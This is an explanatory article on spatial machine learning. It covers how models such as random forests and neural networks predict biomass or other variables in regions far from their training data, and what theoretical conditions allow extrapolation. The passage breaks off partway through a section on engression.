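# Spatial machine learning and the conditions under which models extrapolate across regions

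## What does it mean for a model to predict outside its region?

Spatial machine learning fills in maps by predicting values for places nobody has measured. Ecologists, soil scientists, hydrologists and economists measure something at a limited number of places, such as soil carbon, river flow or village wealth, and fit a model that links those measurements to information available everywhere. The model tends to do best close to its measurements. Prediction becomes difficult for places that are far from all of them, or unlike all of them, such as the next mountain range, a country with no survey, or sometimes most of a continent.

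### From forest plots to a finished map

Forest biomass illustrates the whole procedure. Aboveground biomass is the dry mass of the living trees on a hectare of land. About half of it is carbon, so climate scientists want to know it for entire countries. Weighing whole forests is not feasible, so field crews mark out plots, measure every trunk above a certain size, identify the species, and estimate the biomass with equations derived from trees that foresters felled and weighed.

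Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used the largest known collection of this kind from tropical forests, with inventories of 11.8 million trees in 191,563 plots across 113 logging concessions in five central African countries. The plots' biomass figures are themselves estimates, with an average error of about 15 percent for a single half-hectare plot. The group combined the plots into one-kilometre pixels and removed doubtful ones, such as those with fewer than three plots or where forest had burned or disappeared. That left 28,225 pixels with a usable biomass figure.

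The next step needs data for every pixel, visited or not. Ordinary satellite images are a poor gauge of biomass here, because the light reflected by a dense canopy stops changing with biomass at around 100 tonnes per hectare, and the central African pixels average 296. Mapmakers therefore combine many weak indicators. Ploton's group used nine measures of reflected light from MODIS, an instrument on NASA satellites, and 27 measures of climate, terrain and soil. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages the output of many decision trees, to predict biomass from these 36 values. To complete the map, one runs the fitted model on every other forest pixel and colours each by its predicted biomass.

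Newer maps follow the same steps with better data. The Congo Basin map in *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* (April 2026) takes its training values from about 825,000 one-hectare pixels of airborne laser scans and adds radar to the satellite images.

Biomass is the *response*, the quantity to predict, and the 36 layers are the *predictors*. The *target region* is the area where somebody wants predictions, whether or not it holds any training data. Each pixel can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each predictor, where a warm, wet, low-lying pixel sits in a different place from a cool, dry one. The space these axes define is *predictor space* (machine-learning authors often call it "feature space"), and the part of it that the training data cover is the *training support*.

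### Scoring the model

A mapmaker also has to state how wrong the map is, and usually has no spare measurements to check it with. Cross-validation gets around the shortage. One splits the data into, say, ten parts or "folds", trains on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test. Two figures then summarise the errors. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and measurement, and it has the units of the response. R-squared sets the errors against the natural spread of the data:

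R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − mean)²

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than predicting the average everywhere. Some papers, including Ploton's, instead use the name R² for the squared correlation between measured and predicted values. A model that is exactly 50 tonnes too high in every pixel still has a squared correlation of 1, so in those papers the offset shows up only in the RMSE.

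With ten random folds, Ploton and colleagues got an RMSE of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, which is 19 percent of the mean, and an R-squared of 0.53. Map users want to know *map accuracy*, the average error over the whole target region. The RMSE is a fair estimate of map accuracy only if the held-out pixels resemble the unvisited ones. They may not, because the held-out pixels had training pixels close by and much of the unvisited forest does not.

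### Why near neighbours help

A model can predict an unvisited place from measurements at nearby places and from the place's own predictor values. In *Spatial Structure of Above-Ground Biomass Limits Accuracy of Carbon Mapping in Rainforest*, Guitet, Hérault and colleagues (2015) wrote that the usual biomass maps rest on a matching pair of assumptions, that biomass stays similar over long distances and that the environment strongly controls it at the regional scale. They added that no landscape-scale study of biomass supported either assumption.

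The geographer Waldo Tobler introduced his famous "first law of geography" as a modelling shortcut. He was simulating the growth of Detroit for a short computer film, and started from the premise that everything is related to everything else. Taken literally, this made the growth of nearby Ann Arbor depend on the population of Singapore, Cape Town and the rest of the world, about 16,000 variables in all. So in *A Computer Movie Simulating Urban Growth in the Detroit Region*, Tobler (1970) used the law, which adds that "near things are more related than distant things", to let the population of each small cell depend only on a block of cells around it. He admitted that the resulting model "ignores most of the world".

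*Spatial autocorrelation* is the measurable form of the law: the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Its standard description is the variogram, a curve that gives, for each distance, how much two places that far apart typically differ. For places s and v at distance h,

γ(h) = ½ × the expected value of (Y(s) − Y(v))²

where Y is the quantity of interest. The factor of one half makes the curve level off at the ordinary variance of Y. That plateau is the *sill*. The distance at which the curve reaches it is the *range*, and beyond the range two values have no more in common than any two drawn at random. Very close to zero distance the curve often starts above zero, at a height known as the *nugget*, because two samples taken side by side still differ through measurement error or very local variation. The word comes from mining, where a stray nugget of ore could make one sample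 quite unlike the next.

Smith, in *Variograms*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, uses a curve with a range of 6, a sill of 4 and a nugget of 1. It follows the common "spherical" formula, γ(h) = 1 + 3 × (3h/12 − h³/432) for distances up to 6, and stays at 4 from there on. Subtracting the curve from the sill and dividing by the sill gives the correlation between two places:

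| Distance | γ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 |

A measurement one unit away is useful for estimating an unknown value. At three units it adds little, and from six units on it adds nothing beyond the regional average. Kriging, the classical method of spatial interpolation, uses this decline with distance to set the weight of each neighbour.

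Biomass in central Africa is spatially correlated up to about 120 kilometres, and the predictors up to roughly 250 to 500 kilometres. Two forest pixels 200 kilometres apart therefore tend to have similar climates but unrelated biomass. Predictions at that distance from the training data depend entirely on whether the predictors are related to biomass.

### Far away on the ground, far away in conditions

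A place can be far from the data geographically, in predictor space, or both.

Large gaps in geographic space do not always mean large gaps in feature space, as Meyer and Pebesma (2022) point out in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*. California and central Chile, for example, are some 9,000 kilometres apart, yet both have mild, wet winters and long, dry summers. A vegetation model trained in California and applied to central Chile would be extrapolating a long way geographically. But if its predictors were temperature and rainfall, it would hardly be extrapolating in predictor space, since most Chilean sites would have a close Californian counterpart.

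Conversely, a place can be near the training data on the map but have conditions outside its range. Ploton's training pixels lie between 102 and 935 metres above sea level, and their annual mean temperatures run from 22.1 to 26.5 °C. Mount Cameroon, near the western edge of the same forest belt, rises to about 4,000 metres. The forest high on its slopes is close to the training pixels but several degrees colder than any of them. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) uses a high mountain range as its obvious example of a place where a model trained on lowland data does not apply.

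Extrapolation is less obvious when each predictor stays within the range of the training data and only the combination is new. Suppose the training sites are either cool and wet or hot and dry. A hot and wet site has a temperature and a rainfall that both occur in the data, but no training site resembles it. For this reason, *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes a widely used software package for this kind of mapping, requires the training data to represent the combinations of predictor values in the prediction area as well as the individual values. A person can't check these combinations by eye when there are 36 predictors.

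Distance on the ground and distance in predictor space usually grow together, because climate and terrain are spatially autocorrelated. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) simulated biomass for part of the Amazon basin with 28 predictors, and found that distances in predictor space largely followed distances on the ground. They note an exception when the model lacks an important predictor, because a distant region can then resemble the training data in the remaining predictors yet be fundamentally different. The Chilean example has this weakness, since the plants there are mostly different species.

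### Gaps inside the map

Whether a model is predicting outside its region depends on the *prediction distance*, from the place in question to the nearest training point. Textbooks often use a different rule, which counts a prediction as interpolation if it falls inside the area that the training points span and as extrapolation if it falls outside. By that rule, a pixel in the middle of the Congo Basin is always a safe interpolation. But if all the plots sit in a few dense clusters, the pixel may be 300 kilometres from the nearest one, well past the distance at which any plot helps. Linnenbrink and colleagues argue that gaps this large should count as new regions even though they lie within the outline of the data.

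Their simulation uses four designs, with prediction distances that increase from each design to the next. They also measure this increase with a single number. In the first design, the training points are spread randomly over the whole area, and almost every pixel has one nearby. In the second, some parts of the area have no points. In the third, the points form tight clusters, and in the fourth, they all lie outside the area to predict. Interpolation and extrapolation are then two ends of a scale, and most real maps fall somewhere between them. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML*, likewise counts predicting from a few clusters to their surroundings as a form of spatial generalisation, alongside predicting in a wholly new region.

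Field data are usually clustered. For three global collections, on soil chemistry, leaf traits and soil nematodes (tiny worms), Meyer and Pebesma compared the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbour with the distance from each point of the Earth's land surface to the nearest sample. The two sets of distances would match for a random sample, but they differ in these collections because the samples are concentrated in Europe and North America, and within those continents around intensively studied sites. The collections merge whatever data existed, and none of the global maps they discuss started from a random sample of the planet. The global nematode map covers central Africa and north-east Asia but has no training points in either.

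The imbalance comes mostly from money and habit. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes it for eddy-covariance towers, masts with instruments that measure how much carbon dioxide, water and energy an ecosystem exchanges with the air. No one planned the network as a whole, and towers stand where a research group had the interest, expertise, funds and willingness to share its data. Coverage is therefore dense in Europe and North America and thin in many of the regions where scientists most need estimates. Ploton's plots are in places where companies held logging concessions. Rolf reports that some countries collect household surveys far more often than others. Satellites reduce the imbalance in the predictors but not in the response.

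### Two kinds of shift

Machine-learning researchers describe the difference between training data and target region in terms of probability. A *covariate shift* is a difference in the distribution of the predictors, X, as when the target region is hotter or has more steep slopes. A *conditional shift*, also called concept shift, is a difference in the distribution of the response, Y, for a given X, so that the same predictor values go with a different response.

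Fries and colleagues deliberately created a covariate shift in the tower data by training on 167 sites and holding out the 40 warmest. The data also show conditional shift because the predictors leave out soil properties and the plants under the canopy. Both affect carbon exchange with the air, but global data on them are incomplete or missing. Two sites with the same weather and the same greenness in satellite images can therefore take up different amounts of carbon.

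Many textbooks use "covariate shift" only where the relation between X and Y stays fixed. Fries and colleagues drop that condition, which suits maps better, because a region with a new climate may well have new soils too. In their data, covariate shift was smallest for later years at the same towers, larger for randomly chosen new towers, and largest for the warmest towers. Conditional shift, a change in the relation between X and Y, did not follow this order. For evapotranspiration, the water that plants and soil release, it was smaller at the random new towers than in later years at the old ones. Their method could compare the relation only under conditions found in both the training and test data, so it could not measure conditional shift under the warm sites' most unfamiliar conditions.

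Mapmakers can check for covariate shift before trusting a map, because predictors are available everywhere and their distributions can be compared between regions. Detecting a change in the relation between predictors and response requires measurements of the response in the target region, and people usually build a model because they lack those measurements. *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility* (2026), a study of models that generate flows of people between places, identifies both shifts as obstacles to moving a model to a new area but mainly measures covariate shift, because the response in the new area is unknown.

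## What must be true for a model to work in a region it has not seen?

Suppose that a crop's yield follows an exact rule, with rain and soil quality scored on simple scales:

yield = 2 × rain + 3 × soil

Nobody has mapped soil quality, so rain is the only predictor. Soil quality equals 1 everywhere in region A, which holds all the training data, and 2 everywhere in region B. Yield in A is therefore 2 × rain + 3, and almost any method will learn that formula and fit the data perfectly. In B, yield is 2 × rain + 6.

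| Rain | Yield in A | Prediction for B | Yield in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 14 |

The model's predictions are 3 too low for every field in B. Each of those fields has a match in A with exactly the same rainfall, so more data from A would only produce the same wrong formula.

### The same relation in both regions

The model fails in B because the relation between predictors and response differs between the regions. This violates the requirement that the response have the same distribution, for given predictor values, in the training and target regions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls this the covariate shift assumption. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, need only a weaker version, in which the average response for given predictor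 values is the same. In the example, the average yield at a given rainfall is 2 × rain + 3 × (average soil quality at that rainfall). If unmapped soil quality varies from field to field but has the same average at each level of rain in both regions, it adds scatter to the predictions without making them systematically too high or too low.

A missing driver causes more complicated errors when it is correlated with a predictor. If soil quality in A were always half the rain score, the model yield = 3.5 × rain would fit the data perfectly, with a slope that combines the effects of rain and soil. In a region where soil quality is 1 everywhere, the model's predictions would be 1.5 too low at a rain score of 1, correct at 2 and 3 too high at 4, so adding a constant could not correct them all.

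Even when a natural process works the same way everywhere, whether the relation between the predictors and the response is stable across regions depends on which predictors the mapmaker has. The relation can hold for one response and fail for another at the same sites. Fries and colleagues expect this for their flux towers because photosynthesis and evapotranspiration depend strongly on sunlight and the dryness of the air, which are among the predictors, while the net carbon balance depends more on processes that no global data layer records.

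Mapping the soil would restore a stable relation, but a model trained only in A could not learn it. Soil quality never varies there, so the data contain no information about its effect, and the value 2 does not occur in the training data.

### Training data that cover the target region

Coverage matters because it allows errors in the training region to stand in for errors in the target region. Let L(x) be the model's average squared error at places with predictor values x. If the relation is the same in both regions, L(x) is too. Let p(x) be the share of the training region with predictor values x, and q(x) the share of the target region. Then

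target error = Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × L(x)

The second step only multiplies and divides by p(x). The ratio in square brackets is the *importance weight*, w(x), and the identity equates the error in the target region with a weighted average of errors in the training region. Take a training region that is mostly dry and a target region that is mostly wet:

| Land | Share in training region | Share in target region | Weight | Squared error |
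|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Wet | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4 |

The unweighted average error in the training region is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 4 = 3.1, which equals the error in the target region and requires no response measurements there.

If a tenth of the target region is swamp, taken from the wet share, and the training region has no swamp, the weight for swamp is 0.1 / 0, which is undefined. The weighted average over the training region leaves out the swamp and comes to 2.7, whether the squared error in the swamp is 1 or 100. If it is 100, the true error is 12.7. A tiny share of swamp in the training region is not much better than none. If one of a thousand training plots were swamp, its weight would be 100, a tenth of the total weight in the estimate.

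The same ratio appears in the standard guarantee for a shifted target, which Simchowitz and colleagues use as their point of comparison. It states that the target error is at most the largest weight times the training error. For the dry and wet land, this gives a limit of 3.5 × 1.6 = 5.6, well above the true error of 3.1. If the target region includes swamp, the largest weight is infinite and the guarantee no longer limits the error. *Engression* (2023), a paper on a method for extrapolating beyond the data, concludes that theories that assume a finite largest weight exclude extrapolation from the start, because they require the target to lie inside the training support.

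For maps, training data that cover the predictor values may not be enough. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) apply the identity to prediction tasks, each made up of a place's predictor values and its prediction distance, because errors can grow with distance from the data even for models that don't use location. Under their approach, errors at wet places ten kilometres from the nearest plot cannot be used to estimate errors at wet places 300 kilometres away.

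### Training data that lie close enough

Dry and wet are broad classes, but real predictors are continuous, and no two pixels have exactly the same temperature, rainfall and slope. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024) also point out in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* that the places to predict are often a fixed grid rather than random draws from a distribution, so the ratio in the importance weight may not exist. Instead of an exact match, a mapmaker can hope for a nearby training point, which is useful if nothing changes abruptly in between.

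Suppose that the true average response f changes by at most K₁ for each unit of distance, and the model's prediction m by at most K₂. Let x be a new point and x₀ the nearest training point. Going from the truth at x to the prediction at x by way of x₀ gives

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − m(x₀)| + |m(x₀) − m(x)|

The middle term is the error at the training point. Each of the other two is at most its constant times the distance, so

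error at x ≤ error at x₀ + (K₁ + K₂) × distance from x to x₀

Suppose biomass changes by at most 30 tonnes per hectare for each degree of temperature, the model's predictions change by at most 20, and the model is off by 10 tonnes per hectare at the nearest training point. Where the temperature differs from that point's by 0.2 degrees, the error can't exceed 20 tonnes per hectare. Where it differs by 3 degrees, the limit is 160 tonnes per hectare, more than half the average biomass of the central African forest pixels. The true error there may well be small, but the data can't guarantee that.

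The weak part of this bound is the constant K₁, because training data give some idea of how fast the response changes within the training support but none of how fast it changes outside. A treeline or a sharp boundary between two soils makes K₁ very large. Strictly, a random forest has no finite K₂ either, because its predictions change in steps. Burt and colleagues avoid the K₂ problem by assuming directly that the model's expected error changes gradually from place to place.

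Their work also gives a measure for a whole region, the *fill distance*, which is the largest distance from any place in the region to its nearest data point. The fill distance times (K₁ + K₂) is an upper bound on how much worse the model can be anywhere in the region than at its data points. For N points scattered at random in d dimensions, the fill distance shrinks roughly as (log N / N)^(1/d). Without the logarithm, halving it takes four times as many points on a flat map, where d is 2, and about a thousand times as many when d is 10.

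Burt and colleagues derive this rate for locations, but the same geometry applies in predictor space, where d is the number of predictors. Ploton and colleagues used 36 predictors and 28,225 training pixels. Splitting each predictor into a low and a high half gives about 69 billion combinations. Real climates and terrains fill only a small part of that space because the predictors are correlated, so the problem is smaller than this count suggests, but it grows with every predictor that varies independently of the others. Adding predictors to keep the relation stable therefore means the training data cover the predictor space more thinly.

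### What measurements nearby can add

Geographic closeness protects a model in a way that similar predictor values do not, because neighbouring places also resemble each other in unmeasured drivers. In the crop example, suppose soil quality rises evenly from 1 to 2 across a 100-kilometre strip between the two regions. Ten kilometres into the strip, soil quality is 1.1 and the model from region A predicts only 0.3 too low. Its predictions are 1.5 too low halfway across and 3 too low at the far side. The relation changes gradually, so the model is nearly safe to use in the first few kilometres.

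Nearby measurements can also correct a model's predictions if its errors (measured minus predicted values) are spatially autocorrelated. If the model has an error of r at a training plot, the best linear estimate of its error at a new place a distance h away is r multiplied by the correlation between errors at that distance. Adding this estimate to the prediction reduces the error variance by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation.

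If the errors follow the variogram in Smith's course notes, which has a range of 6, correcting a prediction with the error at one training plot removes 32 percent of the error variance when the plot is at distance 1, and 5 percent when it is at distance 3. Several plots together remove more. If all of them lie beyond the range, their errors are uncorrelated with the error at the new place, so an underestimate at the plots is no evidence of an underestimate there, and the best guess for the correction is zero.

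Some common correlation functions approach zero without reaching it. Brenning and Suesse simulate errors whose correlation at distance h is exp(−h/ρ), where ρ is a twentieth or a tenth of the width of the map. At a distance of 3ρ, the correlation is 0.05, and using one neighbour reduces the error variance by 0.25%.

A random forest has no explicit step of this kind, but it can use the same similarity between nearby places, because neighbouring pixels have nearly identical predictor values and tend to receive similar predictions. This also works only within the range of spatial autocorrelation, which is about 120 kilometres for central African biomass. Beyond that range, the learned relationship between the predictors and the outcome must hold without local correction.

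### An assumption in place of data

Data alone cannot determine how the relation continues outside the training support. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states the general principle that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree as closely as one likes inside the window and differ arbitrarily outside it. The paper's example is a sine wave, which a polynomial can imitate between −π and π. With terms up to the thirteenth power, the standard polynomial approximation stays within 0.0001 of the wave throughout that window. At 3π, the wave has returned to 0, while the polynomial has reached about 234. Unless the measurements were almost free of noise, one could not tell from tests inside the window which of the two had produced the data.

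Choosing between continuations requires an assumption about the form of the function. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) gives two examples of sufficient assumptions. One builds the function from a fixed list of known components, so the training data only need to determine their coefficients. The other allows any smooth shape inside the training support but requires the function to continue as a straight line outside it. For a biomass model trained on Ploton's pixels, the straight-line assumption would determine a prediction for the cold upper slopes of Mount Cameroon, but the training data could not show whether that prediction was right.

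Strong smoothness can also substitute for coverage. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study certain *holomorphic* functions, which are so smooth that their values in one small area determine them everywhere else. They prove that for these functions the error shrinks towards zero as noise-free data accumulate, even if every target point lies outside the training range. The usual guarantees, by contrast, add to the training error a penalty for the distance between the training and target distributions. If each of d predictors runs from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1 + δ in the target, that penalty grows in proportion to δ√d, however much training data there is.

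The permitted distance depends on how smooth the function is. In their setting, a list of numbers records how roughly the function may vary with each input, and the sum must stay below a limit. For the error to fall roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training points, the sum may be at most 0.36 of a fixed allowance if the target stretches the range of every input by 10 percent, and at most 0.06 if it stretches the range by 50 percent. Many physical equations have solutions this smooth, and the experiments include fluid flow and a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Forests and farms fit this theory less well. A response that stays flat up to a drought threshold and then drops is not holomorphic, and mapmakers can rarely rule out such a threshold beyond the range of their training data.

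### New combinations of familiar values

Extrapolation is milder where only the combination of predictor values is new, a case that *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* names in its title. The simplest remedy is an additive model, in which each predictor makes its own contribution, of any shape, and the contributions add up:

f(temperature, rainfall) = f₁(temperature) + f₂(rainfall)

Suppose biomass averages 200 tonnes per hectare at cool, wet sites, 120 at cool, dry sites and 100 at hot, dry sites, and no training site is hot and wet. Hot, dry sites average 20 tonnes less than cool, dry ones, so a hot, wet site should have 200 − 20 = 180 tonnes per hectare.

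Without the cool, dry sites, the data would be consistent with any prediction for hot, wet sites. One could add any number to the contribution of "hot", subtract it from that of "dry", and still fit the hot, dry sites and the cool, wet sites exactly. The prediction for hot, wet sites would change by that number.

Dong and Ma (2022) prove in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that an additive model extrapolates to every combination of known classes if the training data connect all the classes. For temperature and rainfall, this condition can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each class and a line between two dots whenever the training data contain that combination. The condition holds if every dot can be reached from every other by following the lines. Cool-wet, cool-dry and hot-dry sites connect all four dots, but cool-wet and hot-dry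 sites alone leave two separate pairs.

Dong and Ma measure the quality of the connection as well. Let τ be the largest possible ratio between the squared disagreement of two additive models in the target region and their squared disagreement in the training region. If the true relation is itself additive, the target error is at most τ times the training error. For d predictors that are normally distributed in pairs, and that each have the same distribution in both regions, they prove that

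τ ≤ d / λ_min

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' correlation matrix in the training data. With two predictors it equals 1 minus the size of their correlation. The limit on τ is 2 for uncorrelated predictors, 20 for a correlation of 0.9 and 200 for a correlation of 0.99. If rainfall and temperature nearly always rise and fall together in the training region, the data barely separate their effects, and a small error there can hide a large one in a region where they part ways. Dong and Ma's own illustration is a model of lightning storms that moves from the west coast of the United States to the east. The range of temperatures is similar on both coasts, but the rainy season coincides with the cold months only in the west.

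The result depends on the additive form. Dong and Ma also prove that ordinary two-layer neural networks have no such guarantee, because two of them can agree perfectly in training and still differ widely once the target region extends beyond the training support. Additivity rules out interactions, in which the effect of one predictor depends on another. Interactions are common in nature; for example, extra rain does little for plants where cold already limits growth. A second theorem by Dong and Ma allows interactions within groups of predictors, such as temperature and rainfall in one group and soil and slope in another, but each group as a whole must then have the same distribution in both regions. They call their assumptions "stylized", and real regions will seldom meet them exactly.

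*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) loosens the additive form differently. It adds nonlinear functions of weighted sums of the predictors and places the random noise inside those functions. The noise then carries the sums beyond the values the predictors alone would reach, which supplies some information about the new combinations. The method also assumes that the response always rises, or always falls, as the noise increases.

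Simchowitz and colleagues show that some shifts also harm additive models less than others. If the response depends on one predictor in a simple way and on another in a complicated way, a shift in the first does less harm. They found the same pattern in neural networks for image recognition and for imitating recorded behaviour, although these had no additive form.

### A bound that joins the conditions

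The best-known theorem about learning in one region and predicting in another applies to classification, such as labelling pixels as forest or not forest. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for every classifier h that a method could produce,

error of h in B ≤ error of h in A + ½ d(A, B) + λ

plus an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of pixels grows. The error is the share of pixels that h labels wrongly. The divergence d(A, B) compares the regions through the classifiers themselves. For any two classifiers the method could produce, count how often they disagree in A and how often in B. Half of d is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, belongs to the single classifier h* that does best in both regions together, and it is the sum of that classifier's error in A and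 its error in B.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. The error of h in B is at most the error of h* in B plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. Their rates of disagreement in A and B differ by at most half of d. In A, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors in A.

The crop example fits this form. Suppose rain is spread evenly between 0 and 4 in both regions, and the task is to label fields with a yield above 8 using a cut-off on rain. The right cut-off is 2.5 in A and 1 in B. A classifier trained in A makes no errors there, and the divergence is zero because rainfall has the same distribution in both regions. In B, the classifier mislabels every field with rain between 1 and 2.5, which is 37.5 percent of the fields. The lowest combined error that any single cut-off can achieve across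 the two regions is also 37.5 percent, so λ is 0.375 and accounts for all of the error in B.

One can estimate the training error from the training data and the divergence from unlabelled pixels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell pixels of A from pixels of B. The more easily it succeeds, the larger the divergence. But λ includes the error of h* in B, which cannot be calculated without the correct labels in B, and those are missing. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) calls λ "unobserved". *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that λ is certain to be zero only if both regions share one labelling rule that the method can represent exactly.

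Ben-David and colleagues expect the labeling rules to differ little between domains in practice. That is reasonable for their applications, since most people agree on what counts as spam. The expectation is less justified for maps when the model leaves out variables that drive the outcome.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports proofs that a shared relation does not ensure success when only λ or only the divergence is small. If only λ is small, the data in the two regions may differ too much. If only the divergence is small, the relation may be too complicated for the method, so that the classifier that looks best in A performs poorly in B.

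The bound also becomes uninformative for very flexible methods. If a method can separate the regions completely, half of d may reach 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100 percent.

### What the predictors can reveal

Only some of this is open to inspection before anyone has measured the response in the target region.

| Condition | Open to a check with predictors alone | Not open to such a check |
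|---|---|---|
| Same relation | Nothing | Whether an unmeasured driver differs between the regions |
| Coverage | Whether the target region's conditions occur in the training data | Whether the comparison includes every predictor that matters |
| Close data | The distance to the nearest training point | How fast the response changes over that distance |
| Known form | Whether the known values link up in one connected piece | Whether the effects really add up |

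One row of the table has nothing to check, but in practice mapmakers can look for known drivers that the model lacks, such as a soil type, a farming practice or a dominant tree species, and ask whether these differ between the regions. This requires knowledge of the place, not data on the predictors, and it can reveal a danger but not how large it is.

If the relation has shifted by a constant amount, a few measured responses are enough to estimate the shift. Suppose yields in region B scatter around the true relation with a standard deviation of 2. The average error over 16 randomly chosen fields would then have a standard error of 2/√16 = 0.5, so the shortfall of 3 would be clear. Sixteen fields would give much less information about an error that changes sign with rainfall.

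## What do different algorithms predict beyond their training data?

Suppose eleven training points lie exactly on y = 2x, evenly spaced from x = 0 to x = 5, and a mapmaker needs a prediction at x = 8. A straight line fitted to the points gives 16, while a random forest gives about 10, close to the largest y value in the training data. The correct value is 16 if y keeps rising at the same rate, but 12 if y levels off once it reaches 12.

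The eleven points cannot tell these cases apart, so whoever picks an algorithm also picks an assumption about what lies beyond the data. The common algorithms differ widely:

| Method | Prediction at x = 8 | If y reaches 16 | If y levels off at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 16 | correct | 4 too high |
| Neural network with ReLU units | about 16 | about correct | about 4 too high |
| Random forest or boosted trees | about 10 | about 6 too low | about 2 too low |
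| Kriging towards a constant mean | 5 | 11 too low | 7 too low |

### Trees keep the value at the edge

Most mapping studies use random forests or another tree-based method, according to *Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning* (Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues, 2026). A decision tree uses a series of thresholds, such as x above or below 4.75, to sort the training points into final groups called leaves. Its prediction for a new point is the average response of the training points in the leaf where that point lands. Every threshold lies between two training values, so x = 8 and x = 800 land in the same leaf as the largest training value, x = 5, and get the same prediction. That prediction is 10 if the leaf holds only the training point at 5, and 9 if it holds the points at 4, 4.5 and 5.

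A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Some resamples lack the point at x = 5, so the forest's prediction at x = 8 falls a little short of 10. Boosting adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree predicts a constant beyond the training data, so their sum is also constant there.

A decision tree treats each predictor value outside the training range as if it were the nearest value inside it. The coldest of Ploton's central African training pixels averages 22.1 °C. For a forest at 12 °C high on Mount Cameroon, a decision tree trained on those pixels would give the same prediction as for a site at 22.1 °C with the same rainfall and soil.

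Predictions are less predictable for sites that combine familiar values in new ways. In the earlier biomass example, cool, wet sites average 200 tonnes per hectare and hot, dry ones 100, and no training site is hot and wet. A tree that splits on rainfall first groups a hot, wet site with the cool, wet ones and predicts 200. A tree that splits on temperature first groups it with the hot, dry ones and predicts 100. Random forests usually consider only a random subset of the predictors at each split, so a forest contains both kinds of tree and predicts something in between. Because the training data include no hot, wet sites, the exact prediction depends on the size of that subset, which is a tuning setting.

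A random forest's flat continuation beyond the training data has the advantage that predictions stay within the range of the measurements, because they are averages of measured values. A biomass map made this way therefore contains no negative values. But the model cannot predict biomass above the highest training value, even where the target region has much denser forest.

### Neural networks continue in a straight line

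The most common building block of a neural network is the ReLU unit, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Its graph is flat on one side of a kink and a straight slope on the other. Because a network combines many such pieces, its prediction must follow a straight line once the inputs are far enough from the data to be past the last kink.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that, for very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, the slope of the predictions along any direction from the origin approaches a constant. The difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1 over the distance from the origin. Ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way in their experiments. The predictions usually became linear just outside the training range, and a straight line always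 fitted them there with an R² above 0.99.

A network trained on y = x² from 0 to 5 would thus predict well inside that range and then continue at roughly its slope at the edge. If that slope is 10, the prediction at x = 8 is 25 + 3 × 10 = 55, while the true value is 64. Xu and colleagues found large extrapolation errors for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Networks that instead used tanh units, which flatten out at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well but not the other functions tested.

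Safe extrapolation depends on the training data even when the relation is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that the network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough data and the data cover every direction from the origin. In the example, the usual rescaling centres x at zero and puts training points on both sides, so the network should predict about 16. The condition is much harder to meet with many predictors. When the researchers held one predictor constant in training, or restricted the predictors to negative values, errors outside the data grew sharply. Training data from a region with a single soil type also hold one predictor constant.

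Outside the training data, each trained network follows a line, but which line can depend on chance. In *Engression*, Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen used air quality measurements to predict nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons other than methane. They trained networks of three to nine layers on only the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon values, with ten random starts for each depth. All the networks fitted the training data about equally well, but their predictions diverged beyond it, and those of deeper networks diverged more.

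### Reading the continuation from the scatter

Shen and Meinshausen's own method, engression, stayed close to the measurements for some distance past the training range in the same experiment, with the same networks. It rests on an assumption about where the noise in the data comes from. The standard assumption is that the noise comes on top of the response:

Y = g(X) + η

Engression assumes instead that the noise enters before the function g does its work:

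Y = g(X + η)

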